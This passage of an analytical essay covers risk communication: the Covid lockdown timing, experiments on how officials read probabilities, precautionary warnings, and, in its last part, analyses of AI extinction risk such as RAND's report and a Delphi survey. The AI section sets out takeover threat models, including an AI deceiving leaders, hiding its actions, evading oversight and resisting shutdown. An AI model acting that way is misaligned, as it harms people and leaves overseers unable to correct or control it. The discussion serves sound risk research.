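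The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on political decisions in November 2025. The *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* does not single out Report 9. It says that by 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated, and that merely slowing the virus would risk overwhelming hospitals. The case counts and the Imperial modelling seem to have both influenced the government. The modellers had been sharing results with the government for weeks, and those results became urgent once officials realised how far the virus had spread.

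### Did ministers act too late?

The inquiry judged the response "too little, too late". It rejected the criticism that the lockdown of 23 March was wrong, and found that the government should have imposed it a week earlier. It said modelling showed that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. It also thought that earlier, milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. But Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that the inquiry found the governments could no longer avoid a compulsory lockdown by the time they first considered one.

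A week's delay multiplies infections by about 2.6 if they double every five days, as Ferguson and colleagues assumed for the early spread, and by about five if they double every three days. But many people had begun to keep their distance before 23 March, so an earlier order would have had less effect than these figures imply.

Critics dispute both the number and how the inquiry presented it. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that the figure came from Ferguson's own team, and that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the inquiry of treating speculative modelling as historical fact. UnHerd (2025) cites an analysis of many studies which found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3 per cent on average, and another which found that countries that acted earlier did not have lower excess deaths.

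The first criticism is partly right. A model can only estimate what would have happened, and the inquiry's summary gives the 23,000 without a range. The studies UnHerd cites don't settle the matter either. Countries locked down at different stages of their epidemics and under different rules, and in many places people were already staying at home. An average across them is a poor guide to the effect of an extra week of lockdown in England. Acting sooner would probably have saved lives, but the number is much less certain than the inquiry made it sound.

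Given what ministers knew by mid-March, the lockdown was a defensible response to a real emergency. Even if the virus had been only a quarter as severe as Ferguson assumed, mitigation would still have left hospitals needing twice as many intensive care beds as they had. The strongest argument for the government's delay is that testing was too limited to show how far the virus had spread, and that restrictions can come too early. Ferguson and colleagues warned that if a government introduced mitigation too soon, infections could rise again when it ended. This excuses some hesitation in early March, but little after the 13th.

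Ministers prepared much less well for the harm lockdown would do and for what would follow it. Report 9 stated that it left out the economic and social effects, so somebody else in government had to weigh them. The inquiry found that officials had not adequately considered the foreseeable harm to vulnerable people. It also found that none of the United Kingdom's four governments entered the lockdown with a plan for leaving it, even though Report 9 had predicted that infections would rebound once the restrictions ended. The government lifted most of the restrictions in England on 4 July despite advice that this was risky. The inquiry found that it again acted too late when cases rose in the autumn.

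## What do experiments show about how people respond to risk estimates?

Boris Johnson's ministers read the Imperial College forecasts during a real epidemic, so nobody can say what they would have done with different numbers. Experimenters can give people different numbers and compare their answers. Much of this work relies on students or people recruited online, but a few researchers have persuaded serving officers and civilian officials to take part.

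### Words against numbers

Intelligence agencies mostly describe probability in words. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express probability. People who defend the practice of using words worry that "65 per cent" makes a guess look like a measurement, and so encourages leaders to act on it. The experts who refused to put odds on swine flu in 1976 had much the same worry.

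Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this worry and a related one with 407 national security officials and 3,017 members of the public. The officials were studying at two American military colleges. Most were American officers at about the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. Participants read invented proposals and rated, on seven-point scales, their support for going ahead and for waiting for more information. The researchers randomly varied whether the probabilities were given as words or as percentages.

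In one scenario, the militant group ISIS was holding three American aid workers in Syria. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound and that, if they were there, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read 65 per cent and 80 per cent instead. Both groups read a warning that the estimates were subjective and the information incomplete. The other scenarios were a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. The researchers also varied whether the odds were good, middling or poor.

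| Who answered | What they read | Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, first college | All scenarios | −0.10 (not significant) |
| The same officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.92 |
| 199 officials, second college | Hostage rescue, middling odds only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public | All scenarios | −0.45 |
| The same members of the public | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.98 |

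At the second college, numbers cut average support for the raid from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. Both shifts are sizeable, at about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). But those officials read only one version of the hostage scenario, the one that also produced the biggest drop in the other two groups. Across everything the first college's officials read, the effect on support for acting was close to zero and could easily have been due to chance. So numbers made officials warier of one particular raid, but there is little evidence that they make officials warier in general. Numbers did not make officials more eager to act, the effect the agencies had feared.

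The hostage result has a flattering explanation. An official with percentages can multiply them:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 = 0.52$$

The raid had only about an even chance of saving the hostages, which is much harder to see from "likely" and "very likely" than from percentages. Another possible explanation is that the percentages described a bigger danger than readers of the words imagined. For example, the analysts called it "unlikely" that the raid would wound or kill innocent civilians. Friedman and colleagues translated "unlikely" as 35 per cent, but according to an earlier review that they cite, people usually read it as 16 per cent. The researchers did show people where each word stood in a list of seven, which should have narrowed the gap.

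This experiment compared estimates given in words with estimates given in numbers. Everyone received an analysis, so it can't show whether officials who have one behave differently from officials who have none. The proposals were mostly uses of force, so lower support looks like restraint. In the March 1976 swine flu decision, the proposed action was a precaution, and officials who reacted to numbers in the same way would have ordered less vaccine.

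People often misinterpret verbal descriptions of probability, even when they are given definitions. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) studied how people in Britain and Australia understood sentences from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Although the readers had the panel's table of definitions, in which "very likely" means a chance above 90 per cent, only about a quarter of their best estimates fell within the ranges the panel intended. Definitions based on how people ordinarily use the words captured more of the estimates, but at most half. American and British intelligence agencies, which share much of their work, had official definitions that disagreed on every phrase.

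The problem is worst for low probabilities, which catastrophes usually have. The panel's "very unlikely" covers everything below 10 per cent, so even careful readers can't tell how small a probability is meant. "Extremely unlikely" in the 1957 reactor study had much the same problem.

### How far officials trust their own judgment

Officials also make estimates themselves. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked people to judge the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Officials who had to use percentages were about 14 per cent less accurate than officials who used words, largely because they chose more extreme values. (With other ways of converting the words into numbers, the gap was 6 to 11 per cent.) The difference was not significant among the more accurate half of the officials, so using numbers seems to increase errors mainly among careless people.

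Friedman (2025) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. He collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 officials at four military colleges, who came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. A typical question was how likely it is that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 57 per cent of the time. When they said they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

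Friedman scored each answer by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. A lower score is better. Somebody who knew nothing and answered 50 per cent every time would score

$$0.5^2 = 0.25$$

The average official scored 0.280, and 68 per cent did worse than 0.25. Officials could generally tell which statements were more likely to be true, but they were so overconfident that they would have done better by answering "50 per cent" to every question.

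Overconfidence can make officials complacent as well as alarmed. Statements they gave a 10 per cent chance of being true were true 32 per cent of the time, so officials who are fairly sure that nothing is wrong deserve as much suspicion as those who are fairly sure of a problem.

Officials made somewhat larger errors, though, when they believed a statement than when they doubted it. To check that this did not come from the choice of questions, Friedman wrote 280 pairs of opposite statements. For one pair, some officials estimated the chance that the Nigerian group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100 per cent, but across all the pairs they came to 110. If each version gets 55 per cent, people asked about ISIS imply a 45 per cent chance for Boko Haram, so the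 wording alone moves the estimate by ten points.

Friedman suggests that this tendency towards false positives may contribute to threat inflation. His example is the aluminium tubes that Iraq was importing in 2002. American analysts focused on whether the tubes were for enriching uranium and concluded they were, but Iraq was using them for conventional rockets. He recommends that analysts weigh several explanations at once.

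If Friedman is right, people can exaggerate a danger even when nobody gains from the fear, a possibility that the usual accounts of threat inflation overlook. But the bias leads people to overestimate the chance that any statement they are asked about is true. An official asked whether the shelters will work, or whether the enemy will back down, would probably lean towards yes as well. The bias would inflate threats only in an organisation that asks mostly about threats. Intelligence agencies probably do, but his survey didn't test this.

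Overconfidence was also easy to reduce. Some officials, chosen at random, began by reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been, which took two minutes on average. They scored 0.274, better than the 0.291 for the rest, and nearly all the improvement came from giving less certain answers. They still scored worse than someone who answered 50 per cent to everything would have, and since they took only one survey, nobody knows whether the improvement lasted.

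Friedman advises treating a "likely" outcome as closer to 60 per cent than 90, and an "unlikely" one as closer to 40 than 10. This suits his questions, since the paired ones had exactly one true statement per pair, making about half of those statements true by design. The advice would be badly wrong for a reactor meltdown, because most years pass without one and a sensible estimate starts from that record.

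### When analysts admit they are unsure

An analyst can give a probability of 60 per cent after months of work or after a glance at one photograph. Agencies try to show the difference by stating their confidence alongside the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argued that "confidence" mixes up three things: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable analysts disagree, and how far more investigation might change the answer.

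They wrote scenarios that varied each of these separately and gave them to 223 officials at the National War College in 2016. The proposals were a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel after reports of a terrorist plot. In the hostage version, the chance that the hostages were in the compound was either 60 or 75 per cent. The analysts had either little reliable evidence or a lot, disagreed either significantly or minimally, and either expected further work to change their assessment substantially or did not.

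A higher probability, closer agreement and a more settled assessment each increased support for acting. Better evidence seemed to help too, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The clearest pattern was in how much officials wanted to wait, again on a scale of one to seven:

| | More study could change the estimate | More study would change little |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree | 5.32 | 5.01 |
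| Analysts largely agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials wanted to wait unless the analysts agreed and had little left to learn. Waiting makes sense when there is more to find out, but less so when further study won't help, because the disagreement will probably remain. A government with this habit would be slow to respond to a danger like nuclear winter, which scientists have argued about since the 1980s.

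Two real decisions that Friedman and Zeckhauser recount from memoirs fit the table only partly. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a building in Syria was surely part of a nuclear weapons programme, but that he had low confidence in this judgement because nobody had found the rest of the programme. Hayden recalled that Bush then decided against a strike. Waiting also carried little risk, since the building was a reactor still years away from producing material for a bomb. In 2011 one CIA official told President Obama there was a 95 per cent chance that Osama bin Laden was in a certain Pakistani compound, and another put it at 60 per cent. The agency had no way left to learn more. Officials in the experiment mostly wanted to wait in that situation, but Obama ordered the raid, partly because bin Laden might have left in the meantime.

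### What the public makes of two studies that disagree

People usually hear about a risk from several sources, which often conflict. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, recruited 646 people at a shopping centre in North Carolina and asked them to imagine moving to one of two areas. In one area, two studies gave different figures for the risk of a pollution-related disease, while in the other the risk was known exactly. A computer adjusted the known risk until each person found the two areas equally bad, which showed how they had combined the two studies.

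When the studies gave 110 and 240 cases of nerve disease per million people, the midpoint was 175. If somebody puts a weight $w$ on the higher study, their answer is

$$110 + 130w$$

so the average answers can be turned into weights:

| Order of the studies | Said which was newer? | Average answer | Weight on the higher study | Share who gave only the second study's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
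| 110, then 240 | No | 191 | 62% | 13 of 58 |
| 110, then 240 | Yes | 197 | 67% | 23 of 94 |
| 240, then 110 | No | 170 | 46% | 4 of 29 |
| 240, then 110 | Yes | 159 | 38% | 18 of 74 |

Viscusi and colleagues emphasized the alarmed minority, such as the 13 of 58 people who acted as if the worse study alone were correct. The table also shows that people leaned towards the worse figure, but leaned more towards whichever figure came second, and a reassuring study calmed them when it came last. Averaging the two orders gives about 181 without dates and 178 with them, only slightly above the midpoint.

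It is reasonable to give a newer study extra weight, because it may use better data, but up to a quarter of people ignored the older study altogether, which is harder to justify. The Senate received the Pentagon's low estimate of deaths in a limited nuclear war before the higher ones. That is the more alarming order, though senators had better reasons than timing to believe the later estimates.

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1999), in *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, again found that people gave too much weight to the higher estimate of an environmental risk, whichever source it came from and particularly when experts disagreed. Smokers did this less than other people. A related study of climate change, *Updating subjective risks in the presence of conflicting information*, found that the effects of outside information could vary across the population,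 so it is risky to treat "the public" as having one reaction. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, warn that regulators may spend money in the wrong places if dislike of uncertain risks drives policy.

Disagreement among experts made officials want to wait, but it made some members of the public assume the worst. A long dispute might therefore frighten voters while their government does nothing. However, the difference may come from the task, since the officials were judging operations that could get people killed, the members of the public were choosing where to live, and nobody has given both groups the same task.

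### Precautions as a warning

Governments that can't rule out a danger often recommend precautions, hoping to protect and reassure people. Mobile phones are the best-studied case. Phones and their masts give off electromagnetic fields, and radiation authorities in several countries have issued precautionary advice because scientists can't rule out some effect on health.

Precautionary advice about electromagnetic fields tends not to reassure people. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, ran two experiments and concluded that precautionary measures may trigger concern, make the fields seem more dangerous and lower trust in public health protection. Building on the finding that such advice makes the fields seem riskier, a later experiment, *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, tested whether it also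 makes people feel ill. The researchers told 137 people that they were near a working Wi-Fi device, but the device gave off nothing. Some had read only that current limits were safe, while others had also read advice such as to prefer wired connections. The advice made no detectable difference to symptoms. But with two groups of roughly equal size, a sample of 137 would reliably detect only a fairly large effect, of about half a standard deviation.

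The extra worry is not necessarily irrational. A person who trusts the authorities and hears them recommend a precaution may reasonably conclude that they have a reason for it. Eisenhower's officials expected fallout shelters to worry the public in this way, and the phone experiments lend that expectation some support.

The usual questionnaires may exaggerate the effect, however, because people's sense of danger depends on the precautions they plan to take. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, a comparison of Germany and Greece, describes an earlier study in which people rated the risk from phones much higher when asked to suppose that nobody took precautions. Advice could therefore make careless use look worse while leaving the people who follow it calm. The question "how worried are you?" alone can't distinguish concern about using a phone without precautions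 from concern about using one with them.

Even a real increase in worry is not always a failure. *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* compares phones with smoking, where frightening people is a reasonable goal because the harm is proven. The benefit of frightening people about phones is much less clear. Wiedemann and Schütz's result therefore matters most to governments dealing with dangers that may not exist, which is also when they are most likely to choose a mild precaution as a compromise.

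### Does a large fear drive out smaller ones?

Some critics of warnings about human extinction from AI argue that these warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as reproducing social biases. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 participants. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

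Participants were much more concerned about the immediate risks than the existential ones, and the catastrophic headlines did not displace their concern about the immediate risks. In a statement from the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems.

That caution is right, because participants could report one worry without taking attention away from another. Legislatures, by contrast, have limited days and staff, and ministers can give only so many speeches. The experiments are good evidence that one fear does not erase another in people's minds, but much weaker evidence about whether a bill on extinction would delay a bill on discrimination, which is what many of the critics care about. Headlines also differ greatly from a risk analysis, as they give neither probabilities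 nor reasons.

### Stories about the reader's own life

The most widely read part of the Office of Technology Assessment's nuclear study was its short story about Charlottesville, and AI systems can now write a similar story for each reader. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their job, family and daily routine, then helps them write about a disaster in their own lives. It supplies an opening and, whenever the writer pauses, suggests a continuation that the writer can accept or ignore.

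They ran two randomised experiments, one with 1,007 people on cuts to American science funding and one with 894 people on cyberattacks against satellites. In each, a third of the participants spent about six or seven minutes writing with the system. Another third read an ordinary story, or vignette, by experts on the same broad issue. The rest used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Everyone then rated how close the issue felt to their own lives and what they thought the government should do. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

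| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite attacks |
|---|---|---|
| How close the issue felt, compared with the vignette | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| How close the issue felt, compared with irrelevant writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the vignette | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with irrelevant writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.54 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person who wrote a story would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the vignette about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. For the difference of 0.16 in the science study, the figure would be about 55 per cent.

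Personal stories reliably made a danger feel close, but they changed views on satellite policy much more than views on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people already had opinions about science funding. Participants who knew little about it shifted by 0.32 compared with the vignette, while those who knew more hardly shifted. If they are right, a vivid story should change views most when a danger is unfamiliar. The two experiments used different policy questions, so their results are only roughly comparable.

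The vignette in the science study was also an odd match for the personal stories. It described a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, while the personal stories were about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. They differed in subject and mood as well as in whom they were about. The satellite study made a cleaner comparison because its vignette also described an attack and its effects on everyday life. But some people wrote while others only read, and the researchers tested the system as a whole, so the gain may come from the effort of writing as much as from the personal details.

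Of the 78 substantive complaints about the satellite experiment, 29 were that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet attitudes changed most in this experiment. In the science study, about an eighth of the complaints came from people who had become absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy.

The experiments were about how an attack or a funding cut would affect the participant, and they didn't test whether people would respond differently if the event were less likely. If people neglect probability, we would expect a storyteller to exploit that weakness. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could use the system to make an invented danger feel real. They think that writing the story oneself partly protects against manipulation, but not completely, because whoever runs the system chooses the scenario and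 how strongly the system steers the writer.

Vivid depictions of harm do not always make people demand more drastic action. Ingram's infographics on nuclear winter seem to have slightly reduced support for a nuclear strike. But participants had little reason to hold back on satellite security, because increasing it, unlike launching a nuclear strike, could not cause the disaster in the story.

### From the survey to the cabinet room

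Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that survey experiments cannot reproduce the many pressures of real decisions, so the average level of support in a survey is a poor forecast of what a government would do. In their study, support for restricting air travel averaged 2.7 out of 7, against 4.9 for the hostage rescue, but this is not good evidence that officials dislike precautions. The differences between two versions of the same scenario are more trustworthy, though they may be larger or smaller than they would be in practice, because reading one sentence about disagreement among analysts is a weak substitute for watching them argue.

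People also put less effort into a survey than into their jobs, and this seems to matter a good deal. Friedman describes his survey results, which showed overconfidence, as measures of intuition. David Mandel and Alan Barnes, whom he cites, examined 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts had made at work and found them underconfident. Perhaps the analysts had more time, colleagues who checked their drafts, or a fear of looking foolish. But Friedman also cites a study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates, which found the judgments quite overconfident at first and better in later years. Working conditions can evidently correct overconfidence, but they don't always do so.

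Everyone in these experiments answered alone, but most officials decide in groups. Groups can correct their members' mistakes, but they can also make them worse, especially when the members already think alike. In 1976, at least one of President Ford's scientists kept quiet about doubts that a survey might have recorded.

Survey participants can't question the analyst. Eisenhower responded to his 1958 briefing by ordering a new study of targets, and McNamara's comptroller challenged a list of missile requirements. A seven-point scale can't record responses like these, which were some of the most important in the historical record.

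Most of the probabilities were also too large. Officials in the hostage scenario with middling odds saw chances of 35 per cent or more, whereas studies of reactor accidents estimate chances of one in thousands or millions. Viscusi's shoppers did see small risks, but of an illness they might catch after moving house rather than the loss of a city. None of these researchers ran a closer test, which would give some officials a full analysis of a rare catastrophe and others only a short warning about it, vary the stated probability a hundredfold, and let the officials argue before they divided a fixed budget.

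## What do detailed analyses of AI catastrophe find, and do they change minds?

Researchers have begun to write detailed analyses of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and forecasters have spent months debating the risk while others recorded whether the forecasters changed their minds. In May 2025 RAND, where Herman Kahn had studied how many Americans might survive a nuclear war, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. It is the closest AI counterpart to a survivability study. Like Kahn, the RAND researchers assumed an attack and studied who would survive.

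### Could AI kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They doubted that estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100, which often fall between 0 and 10 per cent, were much use for policy. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, they supplied scenarios and damage but no probabilities.

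They also set a very strict standard for extinction. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people, or about eight billion, would leave more than 800,000 alive, so it would not count as an extinction threat and would still support RAND's hypothesis.

The first scenario was nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, lists three ways AI might cause one. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or an AI could break into the systems that control the weapons. RAND's team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. The nine nuclear states have more than 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everybody or irradiate all the world's farmland. Even if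 an AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Some nuclear winter researchers estimate that a large war would starve five billion people, but that would not change RAND's conclusion, because it would still fall short of extinction.

The team took pandemics more seriously. They thought that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected. But some communities would cut themselves off, and to cause extinction an AI would have to reach them afterwards. It would also need human helpers or generally capable robots. Its power supply and data centres would almost certainly shut down as the people who ran them died. The team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, and could not rule it out.

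In the third scenario, malicious geoengineering, an AI organises the secret manufacture of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", which comes close to refuting the hypothesis. The researchers kept the hypothesis because they could not see what AI would contribute.

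They concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, though not impossible, and that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

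Vermeer accepts that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The team judged each scenario mainly by whether it could cause human extinction on its own, which understates the risk. They acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine methods. A pathogen would not have to be more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where people had survived, and the next natural disaster could kill a small remaining population.

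Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics, and funding AI safety research, which he thinks is worthwhile even for people who doubt that AI could cause extinction. These measures would all help against human attackers too. His team found that nuclear weapons can't kill everyone, but the combined attack is still a reason for arms restraint. He opposes shutting AI development down as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He may be right, but a reader could accept every calculation and still want a shutdown, because his team estimated neither the chance of extinction nor the value of the benefits.

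### What loss of control would change

A month later the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on extinction risks, published *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The group objected that RAND's researchers had tried to guess what something much smarter than themselves would do, and had given no reason why an advanced AI would use only three methods. This is true, but the same objection would apply to any list of methods. One reader replied that the group should have offered a method of its own.

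The group's main argument is better. It is that an AI would need to do far less to take control of society than to kill everyone directly. Conquerors seldom kill everybody in the territory they want. In May 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people by the group's figure, about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time.

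The Dutch example doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded, whereas an AI would first have to acquire an army. Most of the Dutch survived the occupation, which ended after five years because other countries kept fighting. Another reader objected that the group had changed the standard, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques that could cause extinction.

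Still, control would remove much of what RAND relied on:

| What an AI would need, according to RAND | If an AI already controlled society |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Needed for deliberate killing, but people might also die out as a side effect |
| Control over key physical systems | It would have this |
| The ability to persuade people and hide its actions | Needed to gain control, much less so afterwards |
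| The ability to run without human maintainers | Needed in the end, but people could keep the machines going while it built replacements |

The first row matters most. RAND's finding that extinction could not happen by accident is convincing for a sudden attack but much less so for a slow displacement, since humans drove many large mammals to extinction, mostly without intending to.

The Existential Risk Observatory has shown that RAND answered a narrower question than its report's title promised, but not that AI is likely to gain control, which is now the difficult step. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight,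 getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That list does not include the ability to survive without people, which supports the Observatory's claim that the bar is lower. But the Axios article, published only in September, also points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

### How quickly reassurance goes out of date

Some findings in RAND's extinction report will last because they depend on things that will hardly change in ten years, such as the number of people on Earth, how widely they are scattered and how much ash a burning city gives off. Other findings may not last, since they depend on what AI can do, which might change within a year. Biological weapons are the best example, because researchers have tested more than once how much "uplift" AI gives people who might want to make them, meaning the extra ability they gain compared with using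 other tools.

In January 2024 a different RAND team published the results of an exercise in which groups of people planned a biological attack on paper. Some groups had only the internet, and others could also consult an AI chatbot. Experts rated the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two sets in how workable they were. This was reasonable evidence about how much the chatbots of 2023 helped with planning, but the exercise didn't test whether they could help someone make a weapon.

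A randomised trial published in February 2026 went further and put 153 novices in a laboratory. Those who had AI models from mid-2025 to help them completed the core sequence of tasks 5.2 per cent of the time, and those who had only the internet did so 6.6 per cent of the time. With groups of about equal size, that is four people against five. Numbers so small leave a wide margin of error:

$$(0.052 - 0.066) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.052 \times 0.948}{77} + \frac{0.066 \times 0.934}{76}} \approx -0.014 \pm 0.075$$

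The true effect could plausibly range from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, which would mean AI had nearly doubled the novices' success rate. These bounds are rough because the counts are so low. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would matter if many people tried, and it didn't test whether AI helps trained biologists, who start much closer to success.

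Developers had already become more cautious about models newer than those in the 2024 exercise. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. That July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, also as a precaution. Both companies were grading their own products, and neither declaration was a report of measured uplift. The declarations are compatible with the trial's result, since a developer can fail to rule out a danger that a trial of 153 people fails to detect.

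An official who read in 2024 that AI gave no significant help and considered the matter closed would have misused a sound result. A reassuring finding about AI should include the date and the names of the models tested, and the test should be repeated.

### What 272 experts expected

Asking specialists for probabilities gives a very different picture. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. It covered 24 risks, and for each one in which they claimed expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

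"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts answered first assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, and then assuming that these bodies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes | With pragmatic measures |
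|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI (pursuing goals people did not intend) | about 17% | 9% |

Of the 24 risks, 18 came out at 10 per cent or more if nothing changed. With pragmatic measures, that number dropped to five, and no risk fell below 5 per cent.

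The definition of catastrophe explains some of these alarming numbers. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values a life at $100,000, and one very bad cyberattack could cross the financial threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when a pilot showed that some of the risks were already doing more damage than that each year. They also warn that a small change in the definitions could move individual risks across the 10 per cent mark.

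It is tempting to add the risks together, but the study doesn't allow it. If 18 dangers each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$$

The total might be little more than the 21.5 per cent for the largest category if all the categories described the same few disasters. They do overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a weapon could belong in either of the first two rows. The experts were never asked for the total, which is the figure a head of government would most want.

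The choice of experts probably pushed the estimates up. They were specialists in AI risk, some had volunteered, and each rated the dangers they worked on. A fifth of the 826 invitees the team could track completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all this, and note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. The published figures are also averages, which a few very worried respondents can raise a lot.

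Comparing the two columns may be more useful than reading either alone, because a panel that exaggerates every danger can still be right about which ones action would reduce. The difference between the columns is the closest the study comes to measuring preventable loss. But the experts were given only one sentence about what "pragmatic" measures were, so each may have imagined a different policy. They were not asked which measures would work or what these would cost. Saeri and colleagues therefore go beyond their survey when they call for measures such as regulation, liability and mandatory insurance, much as Vermeer went beyond his analysis when he rejected a shutdown.

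### Why the two methods point in different directions

A newspaper could fairly report that RAND finds it very hard for AI to kill everyone, and that experts in a Delphi study see a one in five chance of catastrophe by 2030. These findings don't conflict. RAND's disaster has to kill everyone, about 8,000 times the million deaths that count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study. RAND also set no time limit and gave no probability.

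The two methods would probably give different answers even to the same question, though. Analysts who write out a scenario must name every step, each of which is another place where the plan could fail, and they leave out any routes they didn't think of. Experts who give a single number can allow for those routes, as Kaplan and Garrick recommended, but don't have to explain how the harm would happen. Scenarios therefore tend to be reassuring and single estimates alarming, whatever the actual risk.

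As with the safety systems in a reactor, how much the steps reassure us depends on whether they are independent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI has a 30 per cent chance of acquiring each of RAND's four requirements. If the four have nothing to do with each other, the chance of all four is

$$0.3^4 \approx 0.008$$

or less than 1 per cent. But an AI good enough to control factories would probably be good at persuasion too. If the first requirement has a 30 per cent chance and each of the others then has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the result is

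$$0.3 \times 0.8^3 \approx 0.15$$

The same list of obstacles leads to a result almost twenty times higher. RAND's team showed that the obstacles exist, but how likely they are to hold or fail together is an open question. That question accounts for much of the disagreement between people who find the list comforting and people who don't.

### Two months of argument

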